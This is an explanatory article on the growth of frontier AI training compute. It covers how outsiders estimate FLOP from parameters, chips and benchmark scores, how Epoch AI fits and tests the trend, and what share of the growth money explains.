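# Why the training compute of frontier AI models has grown smoothly

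## What training compute is and how outsiders estimate it

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic computers do to fit an AI model to its data. For the largest models, it has grown about four- to fivefold a year for more than a decade, and the growth is close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. This steadiness is a little odd, because the companies that train these models compete, each decides how large to make its next model, and no rule requires them to keep a common pace.

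In the 2024 podcast episode *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Daniel Filan asked Sevilla why training compute has grown so smoothly. Sevilla directs Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a public database of more than 3,200 AI systems and tracks how much compute went into them. Filan had seen the figure of 5 × 10²⁵ operations on Epoch's dashboard, and he recalled that a story the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote around 2021 about the years ahead had given the same number for the best model of 2024. Sevilla replied that the question kept him awake at night and that he had only guesses. One was that developers learn from each increase in size and fear wasting money on a giant run that goes wrong. Another was that a large run gets cheaper if developers wait.

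Many of the dots on the chart are outsiders' estimates of training compute, and a few are close to guesses.

### What the chart plots

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which chip makers use to quote speed. An AI model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training run is one continuous process of adjusting them on a set of chips. The training data for a language model is text, which software first splits into words or pieces of words called tokens.

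Most of the arithmetic has usually gone into pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Post-training comes afterwards and covers everything that improves the pretrained model, including reinforcement learning, where the developer rewards good answers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes much the same process in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 OpenAI post, in which developers build a large computer, pretrain a predictor on it, and then use other techniques to draw out what the predictor can already do. Before a run starts, the developer also has to choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is. A bad choice can spoil the run.

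Training compute is the total FLOP used for pretraining and post-training one released model. It excludes earlier experiments, which can be extensive.

Researchers care about training compute because it is a good predictor of how capable a model will be. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past runs, that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data or its compute. In the usual form, each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the error that training can still remove. Researchers can only find out by experiment how far the formula holds beyond the sizes already tried.

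Ordinary charts cannot show growth of this kind. By the estimates of Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, released in 2020, and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in 2023. On a chart tall enough for GPT-4, GPT-3 would sit at one and a half per cent of the height, practically on the floor. A logarithmic chart gives every factor of ten (an order of magnitude) the same height on the page, so that steady multiplication becomes a straight line. The slope of that line is the number of orders of magnitude per year. Growth of 4x a year is about 0.6, because 10 to the power 0.6 is about 4, and the 5x a year that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives for frontier language models is about 0.7, a doubling every 5.2 months. Slopes add where factors multiply: ten years at 0.6 make six orders of magnitude, or a millionfold. ("Frontier" here means, roughly, the ten largest models by training compute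 at the time of release.)

### Counting the operations

If a developer publishes the size of a model and the amount of text it saw, an outsider can more or less count the FLOP. Each token passes forward through the model to produce a prediction, and on the way nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Then comes a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. It costs about twice as much, for a reason that Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* spells out. In each layer of the model the computer has to find how the error depends on the layer's own parameters, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the correction can travel further back. Each of those jobs takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Two plus four is six, hence the rule of thumb:

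training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. Six times 175 billion times 300 billion is 3.15 × 10²³, which is where the figure of 3 × 10²³ comes from.

In this formula, text that the model goes through twice counts twice. More importantly, many recent models are sparse, meaning that each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only those should be counted. GPT-4 seems to be such a model. Patel and Wong (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* that it has more than a trillion parameters and does not use all of them for every token, so using the full parameter count would overestimate its training compute. A count based on pretraining text also misses post-training, which used to make little difference. In late 2025, however, the news site Transformer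 reported in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that the cost of effective post-training was becoming comparable with that of pretraining.

### Counting the chips

For GPT-4 OpenAI published neither the parameters nor the tokens. The alternative is to start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

(Both this method and the previous one go back at least to Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who used them at OpenAI in 2018, as Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* acknowledges.)

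Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips, and the work never divides perfectly among thousands of them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, puts the typical range for large runs at 30% to 50%. Peak speed also depends on the number format, because a chip runs faster when it stores each number with fewer digits. For MedBERT, a small medical model, Epoch knew the chip and the training time but not the number format, which alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

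The chip figures for GPT-4 are leaked. They come by way of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the semiconductor industry, and OpenAI did not publish them. In the version that Transformer repeats, OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s (an Nvidia chip from 2020) for 90 to 100 days. An online repost of the leak, *GPT-4 Tokens*, adds a utilisation of 32% to 36% and blames part of the shortfall on failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model. An A100 peaks at about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the 16-bit format common for training. So:

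25,000 chips × 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 1/3 × 95 days (8.2 million seconds) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Using the low end of both ranges gives about 1.9 × 10²⁵, and using the high end gives about 2.4 × 10²⁵. The estimate is less certain than this narrow spread suggests. A later article by SemiAnalysis gives about 20,000 A100s instead of 25,000, with the same duration and the same total of 2.15 × 10²⁵. With a fifth fewer chips, reaching that total requires a utilisation of around 42%, well above the leaked range, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. A discrepancy of this size hardly shows on a logarithmic chart. The larger worry is that both versions trace back to one firm, so their agreement on the total is weak confirmation.

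When Epoch has the information for either method, it prefers to count operations, precisely because the hardware method usually needs an assumption about utilisation.

### Working back from test scores

When a developer discloses almost nothing, outsiders can still estimate training compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Epoch AI collects models with known training compute and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then uses the curve to find how much compute corresponds to the new model's score. Epoch combines the estimates from many benchmarks with whatever it knows about the developer's chips, and checks that the results stay reasonable when it leaves out some of the scores.

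Sevilla walked Filan through the estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, which was announced in December 2023. Epoch first made a hardware estimate from a guess at how many of Google's own chips were used and for how long. It then made a benchmark estimate from the scores Google had released with the model. Both came out at around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Sevilla warned that the number could be off by a factor of five. Filan had found this number uncannily close to Kokotajlo's, but the match is less impressive given that the true value could be anywhere between 10²⁵ and 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

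The method estimates the compute a typical model would need to reach those scores, so the estimate is too high for a developer with unusually good methods and too low for one that relies on brute force. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, may be an example of brute force. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. An estimate from test scores alone would therefore probably have understated its size. Epoch reduces this error by fitting its curves to models of similar efficiency, but cannot eliminate it.

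This error is awkward for a study of smoothness because it pulls unusual models towards the average. If a company had quietly used five times as much compute as anyone else, but used it badly, the benchmark method might well have put the estimate for its model close to the trend line. Hardware estimates have a milder form of the same weakness whenever Epoch fills a gap by comparison with typical runs. It is hard to say how much of the apparent smoothness comes from these errors. They don't affect the GPT-3 estimate, which needs only the model's size and the amount of training data.

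### How wrong the dots can be

Epoch AI attaches a label to each entry in its database, and each label stands for a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of an estimate that typically falls under "Speculative". (The label describes the shakiest of three values, the other two being parameters and dataset size, so the compute figure for a given model may be better than its label.)

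These factors are easier to judge when converted to time. At growth of 4x to 5x a year, a factor of 3 equals eight or nine months of growth, a factor of 10 about a year and a half, and a factor of 31 more than two years. Independent errors of this size barely change the slope of the trend over a decade in which compute rose by six orders of magnitude or more. But they can hide a real jump in a single year or make one appear where there was none.

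The date at which a model is plotted is also uncertain. Epoch uses the public release date, because outsiders often don't know when training began. Delaying an announcement by one month shifts the model's dot by the equivalent of 12% to 14% in compute. Sevilla told Filan to expect companies' unreleased models to be two or even four times larger than the ones already out.

### What developers disclose now

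By 2024, Sevilla was complaining that the leading companies had become reluctant to share details, though he understood why, since the numbers are useful to competitors. Epoch's *Please Report Your Compute* had asked researchers to report their compute routinely, but developers at the frontier have not done so.

As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The record stood at least partly because outsiders had too little information to estimate the compute of later models, some of which may have used more. Even the size of xAI's largest run is disputed. Transformer mentions suggestions of 10²⁷ FLOP and other estimates closer to 10²⁶.

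Outsiders do have better information about whole companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the total compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models for customers). Josh You, in an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Data centres are another source of evidence, since satellite images and building permits reveal much about their size. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. That is roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as Epoch's estimate for the whole of Grok 4.

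All of these are upper limits on the compute of a single training run, because developers also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments. To estimate one run's compute, outsiders have to guess how many chips it used, for how long, and how efficiently. Estimates for 2026 models often use the hardware formula with assumed values for most of its factors.

In November 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders a different kind of evidence by publishing the log-perplexity of its pretrained models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is a model's average error in predicting the next token, measured here on material kept out of training. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, that material is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, and developers normally guard such figures as trade secrets. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91,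 and the newest models below 0.8 (lower is better). Microsoft then reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, using the same test material and the same way of splitting text into tokens. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that most other comparisons between companies will be harder, because developers split text differently and train on different data.

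These are measurements of error, but the chart is in FLOP. A company can lower its model's error with more compute or with better methods, and outsiders can't tell which it used. They could use a scaling law to convert error into compute only if they knew the model's architecture, data and training settings, which the companies keep secret.

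## How regular the growth has been

"Smooth" can mean that training compute has grown at about the same rate for years, that individual models lie close to the trend line, or that each developer makes its next model only a little larger than its last. Growth can be smooth in one of these senses but not another. For example, a company that increased its training compute a hundredfold every three years would average 4.6x a year, and a handful of such companies, jumping at different times, would together produce a fairly straight line.

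The growth rate at the frontier has been fairly steady since about 2018, and it was faster before. The scatter around the trend line is larger than it looks on the charts. A developer can also take large steps. Epoch AI estimates that xAI increased its training compute at least tenfold twice in a row, from Grok-1 to Grok-2 and from Grok-2 to Grok 3, in under 16 months.

### Measuring the rate

Amodei and Hernandez made the first well-known measurement in 2018, in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. They chose about 15 fairly famous results that used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate how much. Compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing system. It doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly 10x a year. For systems from 1959 to 2012, they found that compute doubled about every two years.

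Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the new rate "astoundingly fast", but growth did not continue at that rate. Extending the trend from AlphaGo Zero would have predicted a model trained with more than 10²⁸ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

"AI and Compute" may have been right about the years it covered. Its end point looks doubtful, since 300,000 times AlexNet's compute is about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP and Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰, over 200 times less (perhaps because the newer figure leaves out the games the system played against itself). But the same list includes a Google translation model from September 2016 with 14,000 times AlexNet's compute, which means the largest models did grow by about 11x a year for roughly four years.

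In 2022, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with more than 120 models and divided the history into three eras. Until about 2010, compute doubled roughly every 20 months (1.5x a year), and after that roughly every 6 months (4x a year). From 2015 or 2016, a separate group of very large corporate models appeared, with 100 to 1,000 times the compute of other models from the same year. Their compute doubled more slowly, roughly every 10 months (2.3x a year). Epoch AI called this last era one of its more speculative claims, because it depends on which models are counted as large. The trend held under several thresholds, but the data were limited.

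By 2024 the database held 333 usable estimates, up from 98, and Sevilla and his colleague Edu Roldán fitted the trend again. They looked separately at frontier models and at "notable" models, which were those that were heavily cited, set a record on a recognised benchmark, mattered historically or were widely used. The table compares their results with two later Epoch AI estimates.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
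|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Notable, recent part only | Feb 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5x to 11.8x |
| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Frontier, recent part only | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| Notable, later fit | 2010 to Sept 2025 | 4.7x | 4.3x to 5.2x |
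| Frontier language models, late 2026 | since 2020 | 5x | 4x to 6x |

Most of these rates are close to 4x or 5x, which supports the claim that growth has been steady. The second row is weaker evidence because it covers only a little over two years, and the rate in that period could have been anything from 1.5x to nearly 12x. The claim is therefore meaningful only over a long period, and these data can't show that compute grew at the same rate in 2023 as in 2022.

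The intervals are also narrower than the real uncertainty. For the 2024 study, the researchers redrew the sample of models at random many times and refitted the line each time. The spread of results shows how much the estimate depends on which models happen to be in the sample, but it doesn't cover uncertainty about which models should be included. Epoch AI's 2022 paper defined large models differently, as those well above the average for a two-year window. With that definition, the 2024 data give growth of 3.7x a year between 2010 and 2024 instead of 5.3x, a difference much larger than either interval.

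### Testing for a bend

A straight line on a logarithmic chart is a hypothesis, and it has competitors. In the 2024 study, Epoch AI compared four:

- a simple exponential, where log(compute) = a + b × time, with one slope b throughout;
- a kinked exponential, where the slope changes at some date but the line stays connected;
- a discontinuous exponential, where the level can also jump at that date;
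- a hyperbola, where the growth rate itself keeps rising.

More flexible curves always fit past data at least as well, so the comparison needs a penalty for flexibility. The researchers used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

k is the number of adjustable quantities in the curve, n is the number of models, and L is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. A lower score is better, and statisticians conventionally treat a difference of more than 10 as very strong evidence for the curve with the lower score.

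For notable models, the simple exponential scored best, but by only 3 to 9 points. When the data were randomly resampled, the kinked curve beat it 42% of the time and the discontinuous curve did so 46% of the time, so these results do not rule out that growth had sped up.

The results for frontier models were much clearer. The kinked curve scored 21 points better than the simple exponential and the discontinuous one 19 points better, and both did better than it in all 1,000 redraws. The hyperbola scored 39 points worse. These figures leave out two AlphaGo systems, which the researchers judged untypical. Including them strengthens the case for a break and lowers the recent growth rate to 3.3x. The results changed little whether the frontier was defined as the top five models or the top twenty.

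The training compute of frontier models has grown since 2010, but the growth slowed at some point between late 2016 and the middle of 2019 and has been about 4x a year since. Epoch AI was not confident about what caused the slowdown.

Accounting for the break barely improves predictions of a given frontier model's training compute, though, because models vary so much around the trend. The researchers also tested each curve by fitting it to nine tenths of the models and predicting the rest. The average squared error was 0.53 for the simple exponential, 0.51 for the kinked one and 0.54 for the discontinuous one.

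### How far models lie from the line

The training compute of notable models varies widely around the trend. Epoch AI's later fit to 428 of them has an R² of 0.60, so release date accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. Among notable models published in 2017, the largest used more than 300,000 times as much compute as the smallest. The range is this wide partly because a model trained on one graphics card for an academic paper can be influential enough to count as notable.

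The scatter is smaller at the frontier but still substantial. If the squared errors above are in orders of magnitude, as their size suggests, a typical frontier model is about a factor of five from the trend line, which is more than a year of growth. *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a 2026 post, reports a slightly closer fit, citing an audit by Delisle in which launches fell within about a factor of three of the trend. However, Delisle's trend was for effective compute, which also counts improvements in methods.

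The best-known evidence that models stay close to the trend line is a retrodiction by Epoch AI. Epoch started from GPT-3, released in May 2020 and trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and calculated the release dates that growth of 4x or 5x a year would imply for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The same arithmetic works for other record-setting models, and the table below adds three.

| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | Predicted at 4x | Predicted at 5x |
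|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁷ |

Four of the five fall between the two predictions, and PaLM is below the lower one by less than a factor of two. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record grew 4.2x a year, the same rate Epoch AI had found for frontier models after 2018. The match is good, especially for the two Grok models, which came out after the study.

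The close fit of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra to the trend is limited evidence of regular growth, because both models were in the data used to estimate the 4x and 5x rates. Epoch AI therefore also estimated growth using only models from before GPT-3, and found 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Extrapolated to GPT-4's release date, those rates give roughly 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4's true training compute is probably between the two, but a ninefold range is too wide to be strong evidence of regular growth.

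### Kokotajlo's forecast for 2024

Filan was struck by the match between Kokotajlo's old story, *What 2026 looks like*, and the 5 × 10²⁵ on the dashboard. The story does not describe straight-line growth, though the match sounds like evidence for it.

In the story, the leading companies of 2022 have models of about GPT-3's size. Models grow much larger in 2023. The biggest take a year to train, cost hundreds of millions of dollars and use a significant fraction of Nvidia's chip output, and going further looks hard. In 2024 nothing substantially bigger appears, because companies prefer to fine-tune and play with the models they have, and the record for training compute stays at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By 2025 making models bigger has gone out of fashion.

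Kokotajlo had trends in mind, including a published forecast of how fast compute would get cheaper, but the path he described is a jump followed by a plateau. The public record for those two years looks similar. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, and Epoch AI's list has nothing larger until Grok 3, which arrived 14 months later with seven times the compute. He got the pause right, and also the level, to within the large error on the Gemini Ultra estimate. His story and the record differ on the jump in 2025. One good guess about a single year is weak evidence for smooth growth, especially when the guess was that compute would not grow that year.

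### The record since mid-2025

Epoch AI's dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, shows training compute growing 5x a year, based on the five largest language models at any time. It shows a total rise of about 10,000-fold since 2020. Growth of 5x a year would produce that rise in a little under six years, so the trend seems to be based mainly on models released by the end of 2025.

Grok 4 is still the largest known training run. If training compute had kept growing from GPT-3's level at 4x a year, the largest run by November 2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 5 times as much as Grok 4. At 5x a year, it would have used about 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times as much. Either someone has trained a model that large without outsiders being able to tell, or the largest runs have fallen well below the trend.

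AI Futures Project's best guess in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* was that no leading company had trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, less than half of its figure for Grok 4. AI Futures Project described its uncertainty as extremely wide, and companies disclose so little that it is hard to see how anyone could make a more certain estimate. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the database had passed 3,700 models by late November 2026, but a new entry doesn't help measure the growth in compute unless someone can estimate how much that model used.

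### Why the chart may look smoother than the growth was

Some of the apparent smoothness comes from how people draw the chart and choose what goes on it. A logarithmic axis, for example, makes large jumps look small. On a chart that covers 13 orders of magnitude in 26 centimetres, a doubling takes up only 6 millimetres. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about eight times the compute of any earlier model, and that Gemini Ultra then raised the record by a factor of a little over two, Grok 3 by seven and Grok 4 by 1.4. The gaps between these records ranged from 5 to 14 months. Growth was therefore uneven from one record to the next, and it averages out to a steady rate only over several years.

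Combining developers may well also hide irregular growth at individual companies. In the years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI set no new record, but AI21 Labs and Google did, so the frontier kept moving. Including only top-ten models also removes smaller ones that would have added scatter below the line. Epoch AI checked part of this by fitting companies separately, and found growth of 5.3x a year for OpenAI, 4.9x for Google DeepMind and 7.1x for Meta. These rates are similar to that of the whole field, but much less certain. OpenAI's could be anything from 2.5x to 10.2x, and counting only its five flagship GPT models gives an estimate of 10.9x, with an interval from 4x to more than 60x.

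There are also few companies to average over. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a historical median of three notable models a year with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. One company's decision to build or skip a very large model can therefore change how a whole year's data looks.

Dates are harder to check. If every company waited equally long between training a model and releasing it, the trend line would shift to the right but keep the same slope, but waiting times surely differ. Sevilla's guess that unreleased models are two to four times larger than released ones corresponds to between five months and a year of growth. A company that made a sudden leap and then waited a year to release the model would appear to be following the trend. Only the companies could settle this, by publishing when their training runs began and ended.

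Epoch AI's database includes only public models, so it omits huge training runs that failed or that companies kept for internal use. Many public models also lack compute estimates. For 2023, Epoch AI had estimates for 44 of 70 notable models that involved a new training run. Nobody outside the companies can say whether the missing runs would lie near the trend line.

Outsiders' guesses could still make unusual models look closer to the trend than they are. Epoch AI says it assumes its estimates are unbiased. One test is to keep only the models whose developers published the number of both parameters and tokens, so that anyone can calculate the number of operations. Three such models are GPT-3, Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which came out in July 2024 and used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute grew 3.1x a year from GPT-3 to PaLM and 3.2x a year from GPT-3 to Llama.

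That is slower than the 4.2x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and over five years the difference compounds to a factor of four. Three models are too few to prove much, and the comparison is somewhat unfair because Llama was not the largest model of its day. Still, growth is slower among the models whose training compute outsiders can calculate than among those where they have to guess, and they have not been able to calculate it for any record-setting model since GPT-4.

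## How much of the growth was bought with money

A developer can make a training run bigger by using faster chips, using more chips, or running it for longer. Faster chips come from Nvidia and other chip makers. The developer pays for more chips and more time, since a chip used for a second month on one run can't be used for anything else that month. So the more of the growth in compute came from chip numbers and run length, the more it reflects developers' budgets.

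### Splitting the growth into parts

These factors multiply together, along with utilisation, so their growth is easiest to compare in orders of magnitude a year. By the figures Sevilla gave Filan, training compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, and hardware efficiency (the compute a dollar buys) grows a fifth as much, by about 0.12, or 35% a year.

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor in the hardware formula, using frontier models since 2018, and estimated the intervals by resampling the data 500 times.

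| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Orders of magnitude per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 0.15 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 0.23 | 41% |
| Length of run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 0.18 | 33% |

Each share is that factor's orders of magnitude divided by the sum of all three, which is 0.56. For the number of chips, 0.23 / 0.56 gives 41%. Over six years these rates compound to chips that are 8 times as fast, 23 times as many of them, and runs 13 times as long. (Run length can't keep growing like that, because a run of several years would lose out to one that started later on better hardware.)

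The three rates multiply to about 3.6x a year, but Epoch AI measured 4.2x for training compute. The gap comes from missing data. Some developers disclose how many chips they used but not for how long, so each rate is based on a somewhat different set of models. For example, if outsiders knew the length of early runs better than that of later, longer ones, the estimated growth in run length would be too low. Epoch AI checked this by multiplying the three numbers for each model that had all of them. That product grew 4.3x a year, and the difference from 4.2x was not statistically significant.

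Rising utilisation might also account for some of the growth. Among the only 22 models for which Epoch AI had figures, utilisation rose about 1.1x a year, which would account for 7% of the total growth. The interval around that estimate includes zero growth, so Epoch AI left utilisation out.

The split doesn't depend much on which models count as the frontier. The number of chips accounts for a larger share of the growth, 48%, among the five largest models than among the ten largest. Starting the analysis in 2017 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6x a year.

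However, averages over several years hide how unevenly chip speed improves. According to the leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100s for about 95 days. For GPT-4.5, released two years later, Epoch AI estimates a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, the next generation of Nvidia chip, and a run of 90 to 165 days. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 63,000 chips and 122 days, which give 3.2 times the chip-time of GPT-4. An H100's peak speed is also about 3.2 times an A100's. The two factors multiply to about ten, so faster chips supplied half the growth, well above their average share of 27%. While a developer stays on the same chip, all the growth has to come from other sources.

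An H100 also costs more than an A100, so OpenAI didn't get the extra speed for free. Estimating how much of the growth came from higher spending therefore requires counting dollars as well as chips.

### What one training run costs

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public estimate, covering 41 frontier models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023.

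Putting a price on a run is less simple than it sounds, because the chips are still there when the run ends. Charging their whole purchase price to one model would be far too much. Cottier and colleagues instead charged the run for the value the chips lose while they work on it (this is what accountants call amortising). A chip loses value mainly because better ones come out, so they used the rate at which graphics chips improve per dollar, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year. The formula is:

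amortised cost ≈ value of a chip at the start of the run × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and the value falls at a yearly rate of 0.32 (0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10).

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire. If the run began two years after the A100 went on sale, that hardware was by then worth about $420 million. The run lasted 95 days, or 0.26 of a year, so at a continuous depreciation rate of 0.32 a year the hardware lost about 0.26 × 0.32 × $420 million, or $35 million, in value. Electricity brings the total close to their $40 million estimate for GPT-4.

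By this method, the cost of training a frontier model has grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. As a check, the same kind of models were priced at what cloud companies charged to rent the chips. Individual costs were about twice as high on average, as expected, since large developers own their chips or negotiate private deals. But the growth rate was nearly the same, at 2.5x a year.

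The estimates are weakest for Google, which doesn't sell the chips it designs for itself, so Cottier and colleagues had to guess what those chips were worth. Excluding the models trained on them raises the growth rate to about 3x, a bigger change than switching methods makes.

None of this includes salaries. For four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B), Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost, including experiments. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of it if equity counts as pay, and roughly a fifth to a third if it doesn't. Hardware accounted for 47% to 64%, and energy for only 2% to 6%. The hardware cost of development rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4, but the staff share changed little because the number of listed contributors also rose, from 25 to 284. Anthropic's spending in 2025 looks similar. Epoch AI estimates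 from press reports that staff and other costs made up $2.9 billion of the $9.7 billion total. Developers' spending on staff has grown nearly as fast as their spending on chips, but it isn't reflected in measures of training compute.

Later estimates of cost growth are higher. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a rate equivalent to 2.8x a year, and as of November 2026 Epoch AI's dashboard gives 3.5x, without an uncertainty interval. It isn't clear that spending growth has sped up. The dashboard's compute trend covers only language models since 2020, and if its cost trend does too, some of the difference comes from the choice of models.

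The record cost of a training run has risen more slowly of late. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost data up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. Had costs grown 2.4x a year, it would have been about 18 times as much. If the record belongs to Grok 4, released in July 2025, it grew about 2.7x a year until then and not at all in the following year. Cottier and colleagues projected a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027, which now looks a little early on the public evidence.

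### How much of the growth money explains

Each year, developers used 1.69x as many chips for 1.53x as long, or about 2.6x as much chip-time, and the cost of a run grew 2.4x. If both figures are right, an hour on a training chip cost about the same from one year to the next, or slightly less, while the chip got 1.41x faster. Developers therefore paid for the extra chip-time but got most of the extra speed at no added cost.

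Chip-time accounts for 73% of the growth in Epoch AI's decomposition. Comparing cost directly with compute gives a lower share. Cost grew 2.4x a year (0.38 orders of magnitude) and compute grew 4.2x (0.62), so spending accounts for 61% of the growth. The interval Cottier and colleagues give for cost growth puts that share between just under half and three quarters. The newest dashboard figures, 3.5x a year for cost and 5x for compute, put it at 78%. They are consistent with the dashboard's estimate that chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49x a year since 2023, because 3.5 times 1.49 is 5.2, close to the 5x growth in compute.

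Sevilla's comparison leaves up to 80% of the growth to factors other than hardware efficiency. He named money as the most important and longer training runs as a lesser one, but longer runs also cost money on an amortised basis. Another factor was the switch to number formats with fewer digits. His estimate that hardware efficiency improved 35% a year assumes a fixed format, so it understates what developers gained from hardware. The 0.14 that Cottier and colleagues use has the same limitation.

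In all these estimates, money accounts for more than half of the growth, or very nearly half, but the estimates are not independent. Most of them use Epoch AI's database, with the same chip counts and the same guesses about training duration. They also cover different years. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of acquiring the hardware for a run grew 2.5x a year, while in the decomposition the number of chips grew only 1.69x. The price of a chip, with its share of servers and cabling, would therefore have risen by almost half every year, which is hard to reconcile with a flat price per chip-hour. Cottier and colleagues found a smaller mismatch of this kind in their own results and attributed it to different models appearing in each calculation. The evidence probably doesn't support an estimate of money's share more precise than "between half and four fifths."

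### One run, a yearly bill and a building programme

News reports about AI spending quote much larger sums than $40 million, because they refer to different things.

| What the money pays for | Example | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| One training run, amortised | GPT-4: $40 million | 2.4x since 2016 |
| All the hardware behind that run | GPT-4: $800 million | 2.5x since 2016 |
| A developer's compute for a year | OpenAI in 2025: $16 billion | about 3x |
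| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 2026: nearly $700 billion | about 1.7x |

A developer's compute bill covers every use it makes of chips, including serving customers. In 2024, Epoch AI estimates, OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and training and a little under $2 billion on inference. The middle of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5, at about $2 per chip-hour, gives a rental cost of roughly $390 million for that run. (Taking every input at the low end gives $130 million, and at the high end $1.2 billion.)

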